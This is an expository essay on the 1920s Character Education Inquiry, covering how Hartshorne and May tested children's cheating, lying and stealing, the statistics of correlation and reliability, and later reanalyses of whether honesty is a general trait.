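# The Character Education Inquiry and the weak link between moral knowledge and conduct

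## Why the Inquiry was set up, and the ideas needed to read its results

The Character Education Inquiry was a research project on the moral behavior of American schoolchildren. Hugh Hartshorne, a Congregational minister and professor of religious education, and Mark May, a psychologist, directed it at Teachers College, Columbia University, from 1924 to 1929. They gave children written tests on right and wrong and put them in situations where they could cheat, lie or steal. According to Biola University's biography *Hugh Hartshorne*, the main sample included 8,150 pupils from public schools and 2,715 from private ones, aged 8 to 16.

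The Inquiry became famous for two results. Children's moral knowledge, meaning what they could correctly say about right and wrong on a test, was a poor predictor of their conduct, or what they did when they faced a real choice. Children who cheated in one setting were also often honest in another. Both results contradicted what most American schools assumed at the time.

### Codes, prizes and general virtues

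For most of the nineteenth century, American schools took their moral lessons from the Bible and from readers full of Protestant teaching. This religious basis weakened gradually. Chicago stopped requiring Bible reading in its public schools in 1875 and banned corporal punishment in them in 1880. Fairchild's history of the movement, *Character Education in the United States* (2006), describes how educators then settled on "character" as a substitute. The word sounded secular, and parents of every church wanted their children to have good character. Unlike the state of a child's soul, character also seemed like something a person could study dispassionately.

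Immigration added urgency. Some 15 million people came to the United States between 1900 and 1915, many of them Catholic or Jewish, and some middle-class Protestant reformers doubted that the newcomers would fit in. The teaching guide *1916 Children's Code of Morality* places a 1916 competition in this setting. An anonymous businessman offered $5,000 for the best code of morals for training children, and the judges included a Supreme Court justice and a Yale professor of moral philosophy. Some newspapers asked what was wrong with the Ten Commandments. Milton Fairchild (not the historian above), who ran the institution behind the contest, replied that the Commandments were for adults, since no child is tempted to covet his neighbor's wife.

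Seventy educators spent a year writing codes, and fifty-two submitted one. The winner, an Ohio professor named William J. Hutchins, wrote ten "laws" of the good American, including reliability, fair play, self-control, kindness and loyalty. The same donor then offered $20,000 for the best method of teaching character in schools. A group of professors and school administrators from Iowa won with a plan that taught character through existing schoolwork instead of separate lessons, and relied more on the judgment of classmates than on the authority of teachers. The movement therefore involved more than children reciting correct principles on request. Fairchild reports that by the end of the 1920s, most school systems had a rule or law requiring pupils to take part in a character program.

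The programs shared a belief that a teacher could build a virtue such as honesty into a child in the classroom, and that the child would then be honest on the playground, in the shop and eventually in the office. William Kilpatrick, a philosopher at Teachers College, told a conference on character in Chicago in February 1928 that teachers should build such qualities in children "so that when the time comes the appropriate conduct will carry itself." On this account, a code of morals does good only if lessons produce the trait and the trait governs conduct in places quite unlike the lesson.

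George Albert Coe, a liberal Protestant who taught at Union Theological Seminary and later at Teachers College, disliked the codes. He thought the traditional virtues were out of date in a society where people depended so heavily on one another. According to *Morality for the "Democracy of God"* (2005), he also found the codes too individualistic and too close to indoctrination, and wanted young people to test ideals and keep the ones that held up. Coe objected mostly to what the schools taught, but the theory of Edward Thorndike, the leading educational psychologist of the day, implied that the teaching would fail whatever its content.

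### Thorndike's theory of transfer

Thorndike asked whether practice at one task makes people better at another. In experiments at the start of the twentieth century, he and a colleague had people guess the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimeters and told them the true area after each guess. Their guesses improved. When the same people then judged other shapes, they improved less, and some did not improve at all. Even within the practiced range, people judged one size well and the next size up badly more often than chance would explain.

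Thorndike concluded that training in one task carries over to another only to the extent that the two share elements. For example, someone who notices that they tend to guess too low can correct for it when judging triangles as well as rectangles, because the correction is the same habit in both. On this view, "attention" and "accuracy" are names for large collections of separate habits, and Thorndike counted morality among the mental functions he was discussing.

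The theory suggests that lessons in virtue will do little to make children honest. A girl who learns not to copy during arithmetic has acquired a habit tied to arithmetic papers and to a particular room and teacher. An unwatched shop counter has little in common with these. A lesson in which the class repeats that the good American is reliable has even less in common with the counter, because the children are only practicing saying a sentence.

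May spoke at the same Chicago conference as Kilpatrick, two months before the Inquiry's first volume came out. He said that if character is a set of traits, schools should develop those traits by whatever method works best. But if conduct depends on the circumstances, the job is much harder: "Habits are specific, and they transfer only to situations that have elements in common." Most of the other speakers took the conventional view.

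Guessing the size of rectangles is very different from cheating, so finding out whether honesty behaves the same way required data on honesty itself. Fairchild quotes Thorndike's claim that people of superior intellect have, on average, superior character, which Thorndike attributed largely to heredity. Researchers in this tradition went on to call immigrants, Black Americans and Native Americans morally inferior and to recommend segregated classrooms. Thorndike's claim is ugly, and it also fits poorly with the theory of transfer, because calling a person's character superior assumes that good conduct is consistent across situations.

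### How the Inquiry came about

Religious educators pushed for such data because they wanted to know whether their teaching had any effect. The Religious Education Association and two other Protestant bodies asked for money from the Institute of Social and Religious Research, which had opened in 1921 mainly on funds from John D. Rockefeller Jr. On January 6, 1923, twelve specialists in education, religious education and psychology met in New York. They recommended that full-time investigators study children's actual moral experiences and measure conduct under controlled conditions, using objective laboratory methods.

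Teachers College agreed to house the project in the division Thorndike directed. According to Biola University, May recalled in a 1968 interview that Coe and Thorndike had each nominated one director. Coe chose Hartshorne, a former student and colleague. Thorndike chose May, a former doctoral student of his who had studied the intelligence test scores of American soldiers after the First World War. Work began on September 1, 1924, with funding for three years. After a review in June 1926, the Institute paid for two more.

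So the two best-known critics of character lessons picked the people who would test them. That is a reason for caution, though it does not make the results wrong. The investigators published many of their figures, which allowed others to argue with them. Hartshorne, Maller and colleagues (1928) titled the collected volumes *Studies in the Nature of Character*. *Studies in Deceit* (1928) covered cheating, lying and stealing. *Studies in Service and Self-Control* (1929), with Julius Maller as a third author, covered helpfulness and persistence. *Studies in the Organization of Character* (1930), with Frank Shuttleworth, examined how these kinds of behavior fit together in one person. The work on moral knowledge had already appeared as a series of articles, which Hartshorne and May (1927) brought together in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*.

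### Correlation, reliability and attenuation

Most of the Inquiry's results are correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to +1 that says how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Take five imaginary children with scores for moral knowledge and two possible sets of scores for honest conduct:

| Child | Moral knowledge | Honesty, case A | Honesty, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
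| Ann | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Clara | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ellen | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The average in every column is 3. To get r, take each child's distance from the average on knowledge, multiply it by the same child's distance from the average on honesty, and add up the five products. In case A the sum is 8. If the two orders matched perfectly it would be 10, so r is 8/10, or .8. In case B the sum is only 2 and r is .2. For scores of any kind the formula is

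r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x and y are a child's two scores and x̄ and ȳ are the averages.

The square of r is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. That share is 64 percent in case A and 4 percent in case B. Squaring can make a weak relation look like no relation at all, so it helps to look at chances as well. If the scores have the usual bell-shaped spread and r is .2, a child in the upper half on knowledge has about a 56 percent chance of being in the upper half on honesty, compared with 50 percent if the scores were unrelated. If r is .8, the chance is about 80 percent.

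Reliability is the extent to which a test ranks people the same way when they take it again. It too is a correlation, between the first set of scores and the second. If a class spells fifty words on Monday and fifty different words on Tuesday, the order of the pupils will barely change, and the reliability might be .9. If the teacher asks for only one word each day, the order will depend largely on luck and the reliability might be .2, even though the children spell just as well as before. A single opportunity to cheat is a similarly unreliable measure, because the child may happen to know the answers that morning or the teacher may be standing close by.

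Unreliable tests make correlations come out too small, an effect that statisticians call attenuation. The relation is simple:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

Anyone who knows the reliabilities of both tests can estimate the correlation that perfectly reliable tests would have shown. Hartshorne and May did this for a test called Duties, which lists a hundred acts, such as helping a slow child with lessons, and asks whether each is the pupil's duty. They compared the scores of 450 pupils with records of how much the pupils misused an answer sheet while taking a test or grading their own papers. The conduct score counts deception, so the correlation of −.25 means that children who knew more cheated a little less. Correction changes the correlation to −.32, which raises the estimated share of variation the two scores have in common from about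 6 percent to about 10 percent.

Since .25 divided by .32 is about .78, the two tests must have had reliabilities of around .78, which is respectable, so poor measurement of this kind explains only a little of the weak relation. But the correction depends on what one counts as chance. Suppose a boy cheats in arithmetic on Monday but not in a ball game on Tuesday. Thorndike would have called the difference a fact about the boy. Someone who believes in a general trait of honesty may call most of it error in measuring how honest he is, put a much lower reliability into the formula, and get a much higher corrected correlation from the same data.

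### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether moral knowledge predicts conduct and whether conduct in one situation predicts conduct in another are separate questions, and they can have different answers. Later writers often treat them as a single finding about whether character exists. A lifelong swindler who could pass any ethics examination behaves consistently, but his knowledge of the rules doesn't predict his conduct. A boy who thinks copying homework is wrong but stealing a ride on the back of a truck is fine, and acts accordingly, is honest in one situation and dishonest in the other, but anyone who knew his opinions could have predicted both.

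The question of whether moral knowledge predicts conduct now applies to AI systems too. Language models (programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it) can state moral principles fluently and can also carry out tasks such as sending messages and running code. Asking a model about right and wrong is easy, but how useful its answers are as a safeguard depends on how well they predict what it does.

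The two questions are separate, but the consistency of conduct limits how well knowledge can predict it. If a large number of honest acts correlate with one another at an average of .2, no single score, for moral knowledge or anything else, can correlate with every one of those acts at more than the square root of .2, or about .45. A general test of knowledge may therefore correlate weakly with one act of cheating mainly because one act is a poor sample of a child's conduct.

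If every child in a class says that cheating is wrong, their knowledge scores do not vary and cannot predict who cheats, even if every honest child would have cheated without knowing the rule. Hartshorne and May recognized this. They compared moral knowledge to knowledge of plumbing or cooking, which a person needs for intelligent control of a situation but can decide not to use. They did not assume that knowledge and behavior go together, or that a written test captures what a child knows. They wrote that what people do may be a far better indication of what they really know about right and wrong than what they say.

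## How the Inquiry measured honesty, and how far it varied with the situation

A teacher can use a written test to find out what children know about right and wrong, but their conduct is harder to measure because most children will not cheat if they know an adult is checking for it. Hartshorne and May reviewed more than thirty earlier tests of deception, including some that recorded changes in breathing and blood pressure, and rejected almost all of them. They then listed their requirements for a test and designed new ones to meet them.

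### What a good test of conduct needed

The list of criteria for the tests, which Fairchild reproduces, has ten items. One was that nothing about a test should make a child suspect what it was for. Another was that the test should resemble what children ordinarily do in school or at play. A third was that the results had to show whether a child had cheated, and how much, without the examiner having to guess what the child had been thinking.

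Other items concerned fairness to the child. Every child should have the same opportunity to show the behavior, the task should have some value for the child, and the moral strain should be no greater than in ordinary life. The test had to keep working even if it became known. Since the investigators wanted statistics, they also needed a test that an examiner could give to a whole class in one school period and score mechanically.

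Some of these requirements conflict. Examiners were supposed to guard against deceiving children in order to test them, yet low visibility depends on the children not knowing what is going on. An examiner who collects papers, has them secretly copied and returns them without comment tells no lie, but the test works only because the children believe something false. Hartshorne and May admitted that no technique met all ten requirements. Only one existing method, which caught children who peeked when their eyes should have been shut, came close enough for them to adapt.

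The most obvious test of cheating, designed to catch pupils copying from a neighbor, failed because its scores were unclear. The investigators made two versions of a short-answer test, with differences too slight for a pupil to notice, and handed them out so that no pupil had the same version as anyone in front, behind or alongside. A pupil who copied would give answers that were right for the neighbor's version and wrong for their own. The teacher left the room, and an examiner gave the instructions and then ignored the class, often by reading a newspaper.

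The investigators tried this on a small group of sixth graders and two large university classes but could not interpret the results, because a wrong answer that would have been right on a neighbor's test might have been copied or might have been an ordinary mistake. Even when they had the seating plan and compared the papers pair by pair, they could rarely tell which it was, so they abandoned the technique.

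### Cheating at schoolwork

The duplicating technique got around this problem by comparing a pupil's paper with an earlier copy of it. In one version, pupils took a vocabulary test of 120 words. For "astute," they picked from a list that included "rigorous," "shrewd" and "bony," and wrote the number of their choice in the margin. The examiner collected the papers, and the staff copied every pupil's answers exactly. At a later session, the pupils got their unmarked papers back with an answer key and scored themselves without supervision. The staff then compared each paper with the copy. A pupil who had erased a wrong number and written the right one, or filled in a blank, had cheated, and the staff counted these changes to measure how much.

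This method meets the requirements fairly well. Pupils sometimes mark their own papers, and a changed answer is visible on the page. A few children may have thought that correcting a paper meant writing in the right answers, although the task was to score it.

The improbable achievement technique used tasks so hard to do honestly that success was evidence of cheating. Children tried to solve puzzles with their eyes shut. For one puzzle made of wooden blocks, Hartshorne and May calculated that the odds of succeeding three times in a row without looking were 1 in 4,096. If all 10,865 children in the main sample had taken this test honestly, luck would have produced only two or three perfect records. A child who reported three successes had therefore almost certainly peeked, even if nobody saw it happen. The method could still miss cheating, because a child who peeked and failed would look honest.

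Double testing compared a child's score on a test that allowed cheating with the same child's score on an equivalent test that did not. The Inquiry used this method for tests of school achievement and speed. In the speed tests, as Hartshorne and May describe them, children cheated by adding to their scores when they were supposed to be correcting their papers, and each child had six chances to do so. Since children get faster with practice, a single higher score does not prove much about cheating. The examiner has to know how much an honest child is likely to improve and count only gains well beyond that as cheating.

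### Games, homework, stealing and lying

Hartshorne and May also tested honesty outside lessons. On a test done at home, pupils could get forbidden help, which the researchers detected when a pupil scored well above what they could do in class. In the athletic contests, children could exaggerate their own results, but an examiner who had watched a child's practice attempts could recognize a claim that was far too high. In the party games, players could break the rules, for example by peeking.

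The tests of stealing had to meet further conditions. The money had to be a natural part of the situation, and the child had to be able to take it apparently unnoticed. The child also had to feel that taking it was stealing from a particular person or institution rather than being clever, and the examiner had to be able to check exactly what the child did.

In the planted dime test, each pupil received a box of puzzles with a dime in it. The examiner showed the class a puzzle that used a dime but did not ask them to solve it, and never mentioned the dimes in the boxes. At the end, each pupil put their box in a large container at the front of the room, which made the return look anonymous. But the boxes were numbered, and the examiner had handed them out by the seating plan, so the staff could tell who had kept the money. A child who never noticed the dime would count as honest, but a missing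 dime is much better evidence of dishonesty than a suspicious wrong answer.

The Inquiry measured lying with two kinds of questions. The staff asked children whether they had cheated on the earlier tests, which the staff already knew, and so caught lies told to escape disapproval. They also asked about good and bad behavior in general, to catch lies told to win approval. One such question might be whether the child always obeys at once. Almost no child does, so a child who claims many such perfections is probably lying. There were 46 questions in all that a child could answer falsely.

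The lying tests met the requirements less well than the duplicating technique did. Children who had not cheated had no cheating to deny, so they did not have the same opportunity to lie as those who had. An unusually obedient child who answered truthfully would also look like a liar on at least a few questions.

The whole battery contained 22 opportunities to cheat at classroom work, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in homework, so roughly three-quarters of the chances to cheat were in the classroom. It also had two opportunities to steal money and one to steal small articles. Hartshorne and May called the tests reliable and valid as far as they went, but acknowledged that the tests measured deception only in the types of situation studied.

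### The children in the sample

The 10,865 pupils in the study of deceit came from 23 groups and spent an average of four hours each on the tests. One group was about 1,000 children from a suburb with both very rich and very poor families. About 1,000 other children lived in a Midwestern city of 200,000. The Inquiry tested pupils at schools in crowded immigrant neighborhoods, including one school attended mostly by the children of Russian Jews, and at expensive private schools. It also tested children in a vocational high school, rural districts, an institution for children from broken homes and an orphanage.

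The investigators chose these groups to cover a wide range of intelligence, income, religion and nationality, and left out delinquents. They did not draw children at random from the whole country, so the proportion who cheated is not an estimate for American children in general. The sample's breadth is more useful for studying consistency, because children from similar homes and one well-run school might have differed too little in honesty to show any correlation.

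### How consistent the children were

Children behaved fairly consistently when they faced the same kind of temptation again. The score for misusing an answer sheet had an estimated reliability of around .78, based on the corrected correlation with the Duties test. Hartshorne and May combined three tests to get that score, on arithmetic, sentence completion and general information, so any one of them alone would have been less reliable.

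The children were much less consistent across different kinds of test. Later writers usually give the average correlation between two different honesty tests as about .23. This figure measures how well conduct on a single test predicts conduct on another, such as whether the pupils who changed their vocabulary answers also peeked at the puzzle. It does not measure consistency across repetitions of the same test, or how well a child's total over many tests would predict another such total. The correlation between totals can be quite different.

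A correlation of .23 corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation. An imaginary group of 100 children, 30 of whom cheat on each of two tests, gives a better sense of its size:

| | Cheated on test B | Honest on test B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on test A | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Honest on test A | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The correlation in this table is .24. If the tests had nothing in common, about nine children would have cheated on both, and if the children had been perfectly consistent, all 30 would have. Cheating on test A was somewhat useful for predicting cheating on test B, since 47 percent of the children who cheated on A also cheated on B, compared with 23 percent of the others. But more than half of the children who cheated on test A were honest on test B.

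In *Character and Consistency* (2002), the philosopher John Doris distinguishes "stability," behaving the same way when much the same situation comes up again, from "consistency," behaving the same way across a wide variety of situations. He accepts that people are often stable but thinks they are rarely consistent enough to justify words like "honest" or "compassionate." He cites the Inquiry as the start of this line of research and stresses that the children were inconsistent even between quite similar situations. In his view, a person may have many narrow or "local" traits, such as a tendency to behave honestly in one setting, without having the broad trait that the ordinary word suggests.

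Doris also points out that we learn little about a person from behavior that nearly everyone shares. Time magazine reported on an early talk in which May described tests of 245 pupils at a Manhattan public school. When instructors watched them closely, 3 percent cheated, or about seven children. When the instructors left the room or stopped paying attention, pupils passed notes. The good behavior of the other 97 percent is very weak evidence of their honesty, because almost any child will behave well when closely watched. The Inquiry needed situations in which some children would cheat and others would not.

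### The doctrine of specificity

Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is not a single trait that a child carries from place to place. In *Studies in Deceit* they called it "a function of the situation," and in a 1930 summary they gave this view a name, the doctrine of specificity. According to the doctrine, the circumstances do more to decide a child's conduct than "any mysterious entity residing within the child." They said that three things determine whether a child cheats:

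- the nature of the situation
- what the child has already learned in similar situations
- how aware the child is of what the behavior implies

The doctrine is less extreme than the phrase "a function of the situation" suggests, since what a child has learned and understands are facts about the child. Like Thorndike's theory of transfer, it allows for reliable habits within one setting. It also leaves some room for moral knowledge, because a boy may not realize that getting his father to do his homework is a form of lying. It rules out only the idea that a single general quality called honesty explains his behavior with homework, money and games.

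The phrase also combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that some situations produce more cheating than others, as when May's Manhattan pupils behaved worse once supervision slackened. The other is that different children cheat in different situations, which a low correlation shows. In the imaginary table, the two tests produce the same amount of cheating, but the correlation is low because who cheats changes from one test to the other. A low correlation therefore fits the idea that each child has a personal set of habits at least as well as the idea that circumstances push every child the same way.

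The Inquiry also applied the doctrine to kindness and self-control. For *Studies in Service and Self-Control*, Hartshorne and May developed fourteen tests and gave them to four of the earlier groups and nearly 900 new children. In one test of generosity, each pupil received a kit of pencils and other school supplies as a present. The teacher then suggested that they might like to give some of it to children who had none. Each pupil put any gifts in an envelope or left it empty, and hidden marks on the articles let the staff trace the gifts. To test persistence, an examiner told an exciting story up to its climax, then handed out the ending with the words run together and the capital letters jumbled, to see how long each child would keep reading. To test self-control, the examiner put a small combination safe on every desk at the start of a long written test. The children could win the penny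 inside by opening the safe, but were not to touch it until they had finished the test.

The investigators found no evidence of a unified trait in these areas either. Most tests in the second volume did not involve breaking a rule against dishonesty, so the similar result makes it less likely that only cheating on schoolwork varies with the situation.

### Ability and motive

The most serious difficulty with the Inquiry's method is that a low cheating score may reflect honesty or merely a good vocabulary, because a child who knows all the answers has no need to cheat. In the 120-word test, a pupil with 115 right answers has only five wrong ones to change, while a pupil with 40 right has eighty. Counting the changes as a share of the wrong answers would correct for this difference in opportunity but not for the difference in motive, since the pupil with 115 may be content with that mark and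 the pupil with 40 may be afraid to take the paper home.

This problem affects some techniques more than others. Hardly anyone can do the block puzzle with their eyes shut, so even a clever child would usually have to peek. The planted dime does not depend on schoolwork, but its value depends on how much money a child has, and the sample ranged from the children of very wealthy families to orphans. A rich boy who leaves ten cents in a box may not have been tempted. Hartshorne and May recognized the same problem with the school kits and recalculated the value of each article for every new group of children.

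Differences in motive can also make a child with a fixed policy look inconsistent. Suppose a boy who is good at arithmetic and bad at sports cheats whenever he would otherwise be embarrassed. He marks his arithmetic paper honestly but lies about how far he can jump. A classmate with the same policy, who is a strong athlete but cannot do fractions, does the reverse. Both boys would count as honest in one setting and dishonest in the other on the Inquiry's tests, and a class full of such children would produce low or even negative correlations between the arithmetic and athletic tests.

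So the low correlations are good evidence against a trait of honesty that holds regardless of what is at stake. They are weaker evidence that children's conduct has no general pattern, because the pattern might be a rule about when to cheat. The doctrine can partly account for this example, since being bad at fractions is part of the boy's situation. But then "the situation" includes the child's own abilities and fears, and an observer could no longer describe it by looking at the room.

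Hartshorne and May studied behavior first and did not claim to have solved the problem of motives. They wrote that they were not belittling motives, and added, "The problem of motivation is not irrelevant, but it is another problem." That is a reasonable way to divide up a research program, but it means that a cheating score from the Inquiry measures what a child did under a particular temptation, and the temptation varied from child to child, even in the same room.

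### Which children cheated more

The Inquiry compared the cheating scores with many other facts about the children. More intelligent children cheated less, and the investigators described this relation as strong. They thought that intelligence helps a child to form social concepts and make moral distinctions. That may be part of the reason, but the more intelligent children also had less need to cheat on schoolwork, so the relation does not show that they would resist temptation better elsewhere. Hartshorne and May reported that age was unrelated to misuse of answer sheets and only slightly related to cheating on the speed tests.

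The social and economic position of the home was also closely related to honesty. Children enrolled in Sunday schools behaved better than those who were not. Pupils at the progressive schools in the sample cheated less than those at most of the conventional ones. But Fairchild reports that children in organizations that claimed to teach honesty deceived about as much as other children.

The investigators did not assign children to Sunday schools or clubs in any of these comparisons. Parents who send a child to Sunday school may differ from other parents in income, in how closely they supervise their children, and in other ways. The better conduct of the Sunday school children is therefore weak evidence that the lessons worked. The result for the clubs shows that membership did not predict honesty, but it does not prove that the clubs had no effect, because they might have attracted children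 who were less honest to begin with.

The evidence about classrooms is better. Hartshorne and May picked ten classes, averaging 25 pupils each, that had nearly the same average intelligence. They calculated that if pupils had ended up in their classes by chance, the classes' average amounts of cheating on the speed tests would have had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around their average) of about 5.2. The actual figure was about 13, two and a half times as large. Intelligence varied between these classes no more than chance would produce, so it cannot explain why some classes cheated so much more than others.

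The investigators suggested that the children in a class were responding to a common influence, such as the traditions of the group, the teacher or the school. The comparison does not rule out the possibility that classmates behaved alike because they had similar homes. But it does show that differences in cleverness cannot account for all the differences in cheating, which partly answers the objection about ability.

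### Heredity and national origin

Some of Hartshorne and May's conclusions about families and ethnic groups go well beyond their data. They said that deception runs in families about as strongly as eye color does, and that children inherit something like a constitutional weakness in resisting temptation. They also reported that children whose parents were born in northern Europe or America cheated less in class than children whose parents came from southern Europe, and that Black children cheated more than most of the white groups.

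Besides genes, brothers and sisters usually share a home, parents and family income, and often a school. Religion and language also run in families, and nobody supposes that children inherit those biologically. The Inquiry tested some brothers and sisters in an orphanage, where all the children lived under the same roof. But siblings there may have spent years together in one home before they arrived, and may have continued to influence each other afterward. Separating heredity from upbringing would require comparing, for example, identical twins with fraternal twins, or adopted children with their biological and adoptive parents.

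The Inquiry's other conclusions also fit badly with the idea of an inherited weakness. Hartshorne and May wrote that no one is honest or dishonest by nature, and that whatever consistency of character the pupils had came from experience before the fifth grade. A general weakness in the face of temptation is also as hard to reconcile with specific habits as Thorndike's claim about superior character was.

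The ethnic comparisons have the same problem. One school in the sample served a crowded district of recent immigrants, and another served a city neighborhood of foreign-born and Black families. The private schools drew their pupils from the upper social levels. National origin was therefore correlated with income, neighborhood and school, and the Inquiry's results show that both the home and the classroom were related to cheating. To isolate the effect of national origin, the investigators would have had to compare children of different origins from equally prosperous homes in the same classrooms.

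The tests could also have put some of these children at a disadvantage. A girl whose parents spoke Italian at home would probably have known fewer English words like "allusion" and "default" than an equally intelligent classmate whose parents spoke English, so she would have had more wrong answers to change and more reason to change them. The reported difference concerned only cheating in the classroom, so by the investigators' own doctrine even a real difference would be weak evidence of how honest the children were elsewhere.

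## How schools took the findings, and what reanalysis of the data showed

Most educators who wrote about the Inquiry quickly accepted its conclusions and took them as a judgment on character lessons. Psychologists later reanalyzed the statistics and found more consistency in the children's conduct than the doctrine of specificity suggests. They disagreed about how much more as part of a long dispute about personality, which philosophers eventually turned into a dispute about virtue.

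### The reception in schools

Writers in education journals overwhelmingly praised the studies, according to Fairchild. Coe, who had nominated Hartshorne for the job, wrote in 1933 that research had "proved the incorrectness of what had seemed to be wisdom." The general secretary of the YMCA in Rochester, New York, cited the results in an attack on the moral instruction at YMCA centers across the country.

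The school superintendents responded with Threlkeld's *Character education* (1932), the yearbook of their department of the National Education Association and the report of its committee on character education. The committee wanted a new definition of moral education and declared, "Relativity must replace absolutism in the realm of morals." It held that no system of values is permanent, but it did not ask each generation to throw out the values of the one before.

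The Inquiry had no evidence on whether a fixed moral code exists. A school that believes in one can accept any answer to the question of whether a child who is honest in arithmetic will also be honest in a ball game. At most, the school would have to teach the code differently. Hartshorne and May drew roughly this conclusion. They called for radical changes in method and recommended that teachers plan situations in which cooperation and self-control are the natural response, build up class morale, and gradually make the situations harder so that general principles can emerge. They also found that suitable teaching could change how much pupils helped one another, at least for a time.

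Writing about character education fell sharply over the next fifteen years. Fairchild counted entries in the Education Index, a guide to education journals that began in 1929:

| Years | Entries under "character education" | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 320 | 160 |
| 1931–35 | 442 | 88 |
| 1936–40 | 176 | 35 |
| 1941–45 | 112 | 22 |
| 1946–50 | 205 | 41 |

By 1957 the index listed "character education" only as a cross-reference to "moral education". In a guide to popular magazines, entries on moral education, moral character and character education fell from 200 in 1926–30 to 52 in 1941–45, even though the guide listed far more articles overall in the later period.

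A third count, from an index of scholarly periodicals, is harder to interpret. Entries under the same three headings fell from 124 for 1927–28 to 9 for 1929–30. The drop followed the publication of the Inquiry's first volume in the spring of 1928, but it may have occurred because the index's publisher, H. W. Wilson, moved the education journals into the Education Index, which it launched in 1929. The new index has 320 entries for 1929–30, so educators had not stopped writing about character.

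The timing does not prove that the Inquiry caused the decline. The historian Craig Cunningham, who made an earlier count of this kind, thought it impossible to draw a conclusion about cause. The decline coincided with the Depression and with a campaign by progressive educators to rebuild the high school curriculum. Critics such as Coe had also attacked the codes of morals before the Inquiry had any results. The Inquiry accounts for only ten entries in the Education Index between 1929 and 1935.

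Character education also came back. For 1996–2000, the index has 555 entries under "character education" and 1,131 under "moral education." Fairchild notes that many of the new programs used methods that seem to ignore the Inquiry's findings. If educators could revive character lessons without answering Hartshorne and May, they may also have had reasons other than those findings for dropping the lessons.

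### The search for a common factor

Julius Maller, a co-author of the Inquiry's second volume, was one of the first to question its strong conclusions about specificity. In *General and Specific Factors in Character* (1934), he applied a method that the British psychologist Charles Spearman developed in his work on general intelligence. It checks whether a set of correlations has the pattern that a single shared cause would produce.

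Suppose that four tests correlate with one another only because each depends partly on the same underlying factor. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their separate correlations with the factor. Imagine that tests of honesty, helpfulness, persistence and self-control correlate with the factor at .6, .5, .4 and .3. Honesty and helpfulness will correlate at .30 and persistence and self-control at .12, and the product of those two numbers is .036. Honesty and persistence will correlate at .24 and helpfulness and self-control at .15, and their product is also .036. For any four tests of this kind,

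r₁₂ × r₃₄ − r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0

where r₁₂ is the correlation between tests 1 and 2, and so on. Spearman called this quantity the tetrad difference. If honesty and helpfulness had some special connection that the other tests did not share, it would usually not be zero.

Maller found a common factor in the Inquiry's measures. This counts against the idea that children have only separate habits, since separate habits would not be expected to produce a common factor. But the method cannot show whether the factor is a general moral trait or something else, such as intelligence, a prosperous home or a wish to please adults. Hartshorne and May had already found that intelligence and home background were related to honesty.

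The factor could also be real but weak. Four tests that all correlate with one another at exactly .2 pass Spearman's check perfectly, yet the factor accounts for only a fifth of the variation in each test.

In 1963 the psychologist Roger Burton asked whether unreliable tests had hidden some of the consistency. Fairchild reports that Burton dropped every test with a reliability below .70. Low reliability reduces the observed correlation between tests. Under the attenuation formula, if the true correlation between two kinds of honesty is .40, the observed correlation will be .20 when both tests have a reliability of .5 and .32 when both have a reliability of .8.

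Burton found some generality in the remaining tests. He concluded that children do bring a general tendency to a temptation, but that much of the variance still depended on the particular test. He agreed with Hartshorne and May that children do not divide into the honest and the dishonest. However, if the reliable tests that remain are mostly classroom tests, they will correlate partly because they resemble each other, as Thorndike would have predicted.

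### How much of the variation belongs to the child

Maller and Burton both used the Inquiry's own data, so any peculiarity of those children or tests would affect their results too. In 1969 the psychologists Nelsen, Grinder and Mutterer tested a new group of 106 sixth graders with six temptations to cheat, and divided the variance in cheating among three sources. The first was the task, since some tasks tempt nearly everyone more than others do. The second was the child, since some children cheat more than others whatever the task. The third combined particular children's reactions to particular tasks with chance. The psychologists attributed between 15 and 26 percent of the variance to general differences between the children.

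This nearly agrees with what Hartshorne and May found, although it looks like much more because a correlation of .23 between two tests corresponds to only about 5 percent of the variation. Suppose that 23 percent of the variation in every test comes from a general tendency to be honest and the rest is particular to that test. Any two tests then share only the general part, so they correlate at .23. Each test correlates with the general tendency at the square root of .23, or about .48.

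The 5 percent figure is smaller because it measures how well one test predicts another. That prediction goes from the first test to the general tendency and then from the tendency to the second test, losing accuracy at both steps. The 23 percent figure measures how much of the variation in a single act the general tendency accounts for. Someone who wants to dismiss honesty as a myth can therefore quote the 5 percent, and a defender of character the 23 percent, even if they agree about how every child behaved.

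A study of different children some forty years later found about as much consistency as the Inquiry did. This supports Hartshorne and May's measurements, and it means the later disagreement was mostly about how to interpret a number that both sides accepted.

### Adding up many acts

A general tendency that accounts for only 23 percent of one act can still account for most of a child's total over many acts. Each act also depends on things unrelated to general honesty, such as whether the child likes puzzles. These raise the score on some tests and lower it on others, so they largely cancel out over many tests, while the effect of the general tendency accumulates because it is in the same direction every time.

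The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of this effect. Take k tests, each with a variance of 1, that correlate with one another at an average of r. The variance of their total is k + k(k − 1)r, because it includes each test's own variance and the covariance of every pair. Now take another k tests of the same kind. Each test in one set correlates at r with each test in the other, so the covariance of the two totals is k²r. Dividing this by the variance gives the correlation between the totals:

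reliability of the total = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = .23, nine tests have a combined reliability of 2.07/2.84, or about .73. The table also shows how well each total would predict one further act of the same kind:

| Number of tests in the total | Correlation with another total of the same length | Correlation with one further act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .23 | .23 |
| 3 | .47 | .33 |
| 9 | .73 | .41 |
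| 23 | .87 | .45 |
| No limit | 1.00 | .48 |

Children's scores on nine tests can predict fairly well which of them will cheat more on the next nine. If the scores follow a bell curve, a child in the more honest half on the first nine tests has about a 76 percent chance of being in that half on the next nine. With only one test each time, the chance is about 57 percent.

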